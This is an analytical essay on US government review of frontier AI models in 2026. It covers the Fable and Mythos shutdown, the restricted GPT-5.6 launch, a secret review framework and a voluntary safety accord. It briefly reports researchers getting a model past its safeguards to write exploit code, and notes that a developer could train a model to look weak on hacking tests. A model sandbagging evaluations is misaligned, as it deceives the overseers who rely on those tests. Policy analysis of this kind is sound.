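One objection to licensing is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They know the most about the technology, so officials rely on them to write the standards. The cost of applying for a licence is also largely fixed, so it falls hardest on small companies, as the cost of an audit does. Exempting less capable models helps these companies, but a fixed threshold will cover ordinary models within a few years.

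The other main objection is delay. Suppose an office can review four models a month on average and developers submit three. If submissions and review times vary randomly, the average time from submission to decision is 1 / (4 − 3), or one month. If submissions rise to 3.8 a month, the average becomes 1 / (4 − 3.8), or five months. The office can still handle every submission in the long run, but it has almost no spare capacity to catch up after a busy week.

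### The order of 2 June

By spring 2026 the US government was already testing models by agreement. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies agreed in May to give CAISI early access to their models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a more formal process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier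 draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order sets a threshold for reviewing a model but no standard for passing the review, which makes sense if the government is only giving advice. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control over when to launch, though it expected the terms to appear in government contracts and industry guidance.

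Trump's order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. This disclaimer applies only to powers created by that section, and another clause preserves the authority that agencies already had. The Commerce Department used its existing authority over exports ten days later.

### Why a rule about nationality cut everyone off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On the evening of 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model. The requirement covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It applied inside the country and abroad, including to Anthropic's own staff. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce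 Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have left foreign nationals in America with access. If a million people used Fable from American addresses and 3% of them were covered by the order, Anthropic would have given 30,000 people access illegally.

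Nationality was even harder to check for business accounts. When a bank sends requests through one API account, Anthropic can't see which employee wrote each request, let alone what passport that employee holds. The company could have asked everyone for documents, but not in one evening, so it shut down both models for all users.

Commerce gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

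The legal basis was also unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second power justifies cutting off office workers in Canada.

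Lawyers also disputed whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights. The government's best reply is probably that customers could use their access for distillation. But the essay in Harvard Law Review points out that the export rules exclude a program's machine-readable code from a similar restriction, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By that logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into an export.

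A company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch.

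OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved the participants, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". Sharing a list is different from asking permission, but the difference is smaller if the company expects to remove any name that officials dislike.

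OpenAI accepted the request as a short-term step but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

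### How Fable came back

Also on 26 June, Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted a list of organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

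The nationality rule had in effect become a list of licensed users. A French engineer at a company on the list could use Mythos again, while an American at a Glasswing partner that wasn't on it still couldn't. Fable remained offline for everyone.

The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of flagging more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to:

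- give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- tell the government quickly about serious ways around those safeguards
- provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic describes these as commitments and doesn't call them the terms of a deal. Some of them continue earlier work. Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another developer couldn't learn from either account what it would have to do to keep a model on sale.

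### The framework nobody can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Much of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. Several officials share responsibility for the review, rather than a single office. During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs their access.

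Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which gives reviewers a better idea of what customers will get. But reviewing a finished model may delay its release by a full month, while an earlier review can run alongside the developer's own testing and add almost no delay.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exemption protects developers that publish their models, and American rules couldn't recall a Chinese model anyway. But on safety grounds, open models seem to need review before release more than closed ones do. The government can still stop a company from serving a closed model if a problem turns up in the second month, as it did with Fable, while reviewing an open model is useful only before release. The exemption also gives a developer that wants to avoid review a reason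 to publish its weights.

The choice of trusted partners affects both security and competition, because early access lets a company start repairs before others can. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America.

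Secrecy brings back the worry about regulatory capture. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The companies that had read the rules were large. Classifying the hacking tests makes sense because a developer could train a model to look weak on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for choosing partners.

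### The September accord

The White House took a lighter approach on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a voluntary accord. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

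The accord had no dates until the signatories met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

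Under the accord, a company can release a model before the auditor reports or after a bad report, so the audit isn't a licence. It could still give boards and officials better information. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees parallels with new state laws, including Illinois's safety audit requirement and California's process for validating AI auditors. It adds that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles.

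### Is this licensing under another name?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the government had created a "de facto licensing system". In its view, the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress.

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, citing two people familiar with the matter, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied this, saying that the government doesn't approve releases, that testing is voluntary, and that companies decide when and how widely to release their models. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele* gives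 a fuller version of the denial.

Setting out the parts of a licence makes the two positions easier to compare.

| | June directive | August framework | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Access by a foreign national to either of two named models | A closed model with leading abilities and security risks | Training or deploying frontier models |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | NSA director on coverage, several officials on review | The company and its board, with an auditor's advice |
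| Standard | Unpublished | Unpublished | The companies' own |
| Time limit | None | Up to 30 days | Dates for setting up controls |
| Appeal | A lawsuit | No right created by the order | Not needed, since nothing is forbidden |

The June directive was a licence requirement in the plain legal sense. The framework is not, because a developer can lawfully ignore it. Whether it works like one depends on what a developer expects to happen if it refuses. Suppose taking part costs a developer C in delayed sales, and refusing brings a chance q of a forced shutdown that would cost S. The developer takes part if

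qS > C

If a month's delay costs a developer $50 million and a shutdown costs $500 million, the developer will accept the delay to avoid a shutdown if the chance of one is above 10%.

After June, a cautious developer might well put the chance above 10%. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, came close to an explicit threat when he told a House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's process (S&P Global, 2026).

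The think tank seems right about closed models from leading American developers, at least for the summer. But its evidence is mainly one order and one request, which is weak support for a lasting system, and the September accord is evidence against one. "Licensing" may also be too generous a word, since a normal licensing law has published criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal.

The missing parts leave room for abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if the rules were secret. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, reports a similar objection to the June restrictions from John Coleman of the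 free-speech group FIRE, who warned of a few people controlling a powerful expressive technology without democratic accountability.

### Was the shutdown justified on security grounds?

Officials feared that hostile users would get past Fable's safeguards and reach the hacking abilities of Mythos underneath. Nobody disputes that those abilities are dangerous. Mayer Brown is sceptical of the legal theory but accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence has a factual basis.

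Critics argue that the shutdown did nothing about this danger. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that other leading models share the problem Amazon's researchers had found, as Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports, so the shutdown took away defenders' best tool while barely hindering attackers. Stamos also warned that the order had set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

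Anthropic's tests support the critics on the reported technique. If every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit, blocking Fable did not keep it from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is the office Kessler pointed to when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk.

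However, officials did not have those tests on 12 June, and a narrow gap in a safeguard can be the first sign of a wider one. At the $100 million a month assumed earlier for lost work, an 18-day shutdown costs honest users about $60 million. If a serious bypass would have led to $1 billion of damage that the shutdown could prevent, stopping the model was worthwhile as long as the chance of such a bypass was above 6%. A careful official might have believed the chance was that high for a day or two, but this is much harder to believe after two weeks of testing that turned up only minor findings.

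The order is hardest to defend as applied to Mythos, because Amazon's report was about Fable's safeguards. The few vetted partners who had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws lost access to it for two weeks.

Review by another department might have caught this. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler told Congress that they don't have to sign off on letters like the one to Anthropic. The government therefore needed agreement from fewer departments to shut down a model worldwide than it might need to approve a single shipment.

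### Other approaches

The European Union, China and two members of Congress have each chosen a different trigger.

| | Trigger | Who decides | Must the developer wait for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation | European Commission | No |
| China's draft export controls | Exporting a listed AI technology | Commerce ministry | Yes |
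| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence or a listed "precursor" trait | Congress, by banning it | There is no approval to wait for |

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to do this, or order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The rules are public and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before the Commission acts.

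The Act comes closer to licensing for high-risk uses such as hiring, where a system must pass an assessment before it goes on sale, though the provider usually does the assessment itself. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreign customers' access through websites, apps or APIs. This is almost the reverse of the June directive, since a Chinese company could keep serving foreigners from computers in China but would need a licence to install the model abroad. The company would know which transfers need approval, and no one would have to check users'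 nationality. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. A ban avoids the problem of officials favouring one company over another, because nobody gets permission, but its effect depends on which systems it covers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover existing systems. If so, both the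 bank's engineer and the attacker would lose their tools. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

### What a government can add

A government can hold every developer to the same rule. Suppose two rivals each have a risky model ready to release. Waiting a month would cost either one $200 million in lost customers if the other went ahead, but only $20 million if both waited. Neither wants to wait alone, even if both would prefer a month of extra testing. A rule that made both wait would cut the cost of the delay to $20 million each.

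AI companies could try to coordinate releases among themselves, but as competitors they would risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

Governments also know things that companies don't. For example, the NSA may know that a foreign intelligence service is already exploiting a kind of flaw that a new model is good at finding. And a government can stop a company from selling a model even if its board objects, which no internal safety team or outside auditor can do.

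But approving a model doesn't control what people do with it afterwards. GPT-5.6 became available to honest and malicious customers alike after its "green light", and OpenAI had to rely on its own checks to prevent misuse. Washington also can't use a licence to withhold Kimi K3 from people who have already downloaded it. A licensing office's mistake can affect everyone who uses the technology, not just one developer's customers. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for an attack that uses a model they approved but will rarely notice a repair that came a month late because they held a model back.

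Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both think the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic wants a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. An order that expired after a week unless officials gave their evidence to a judge would fit both proposals. Under such a rule, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Fable on the evening of 12 June, but by 19 June it would have had to explain to a judge why an exploit that Claude Haiku 4.5 could also write justified keeping Fable offline.
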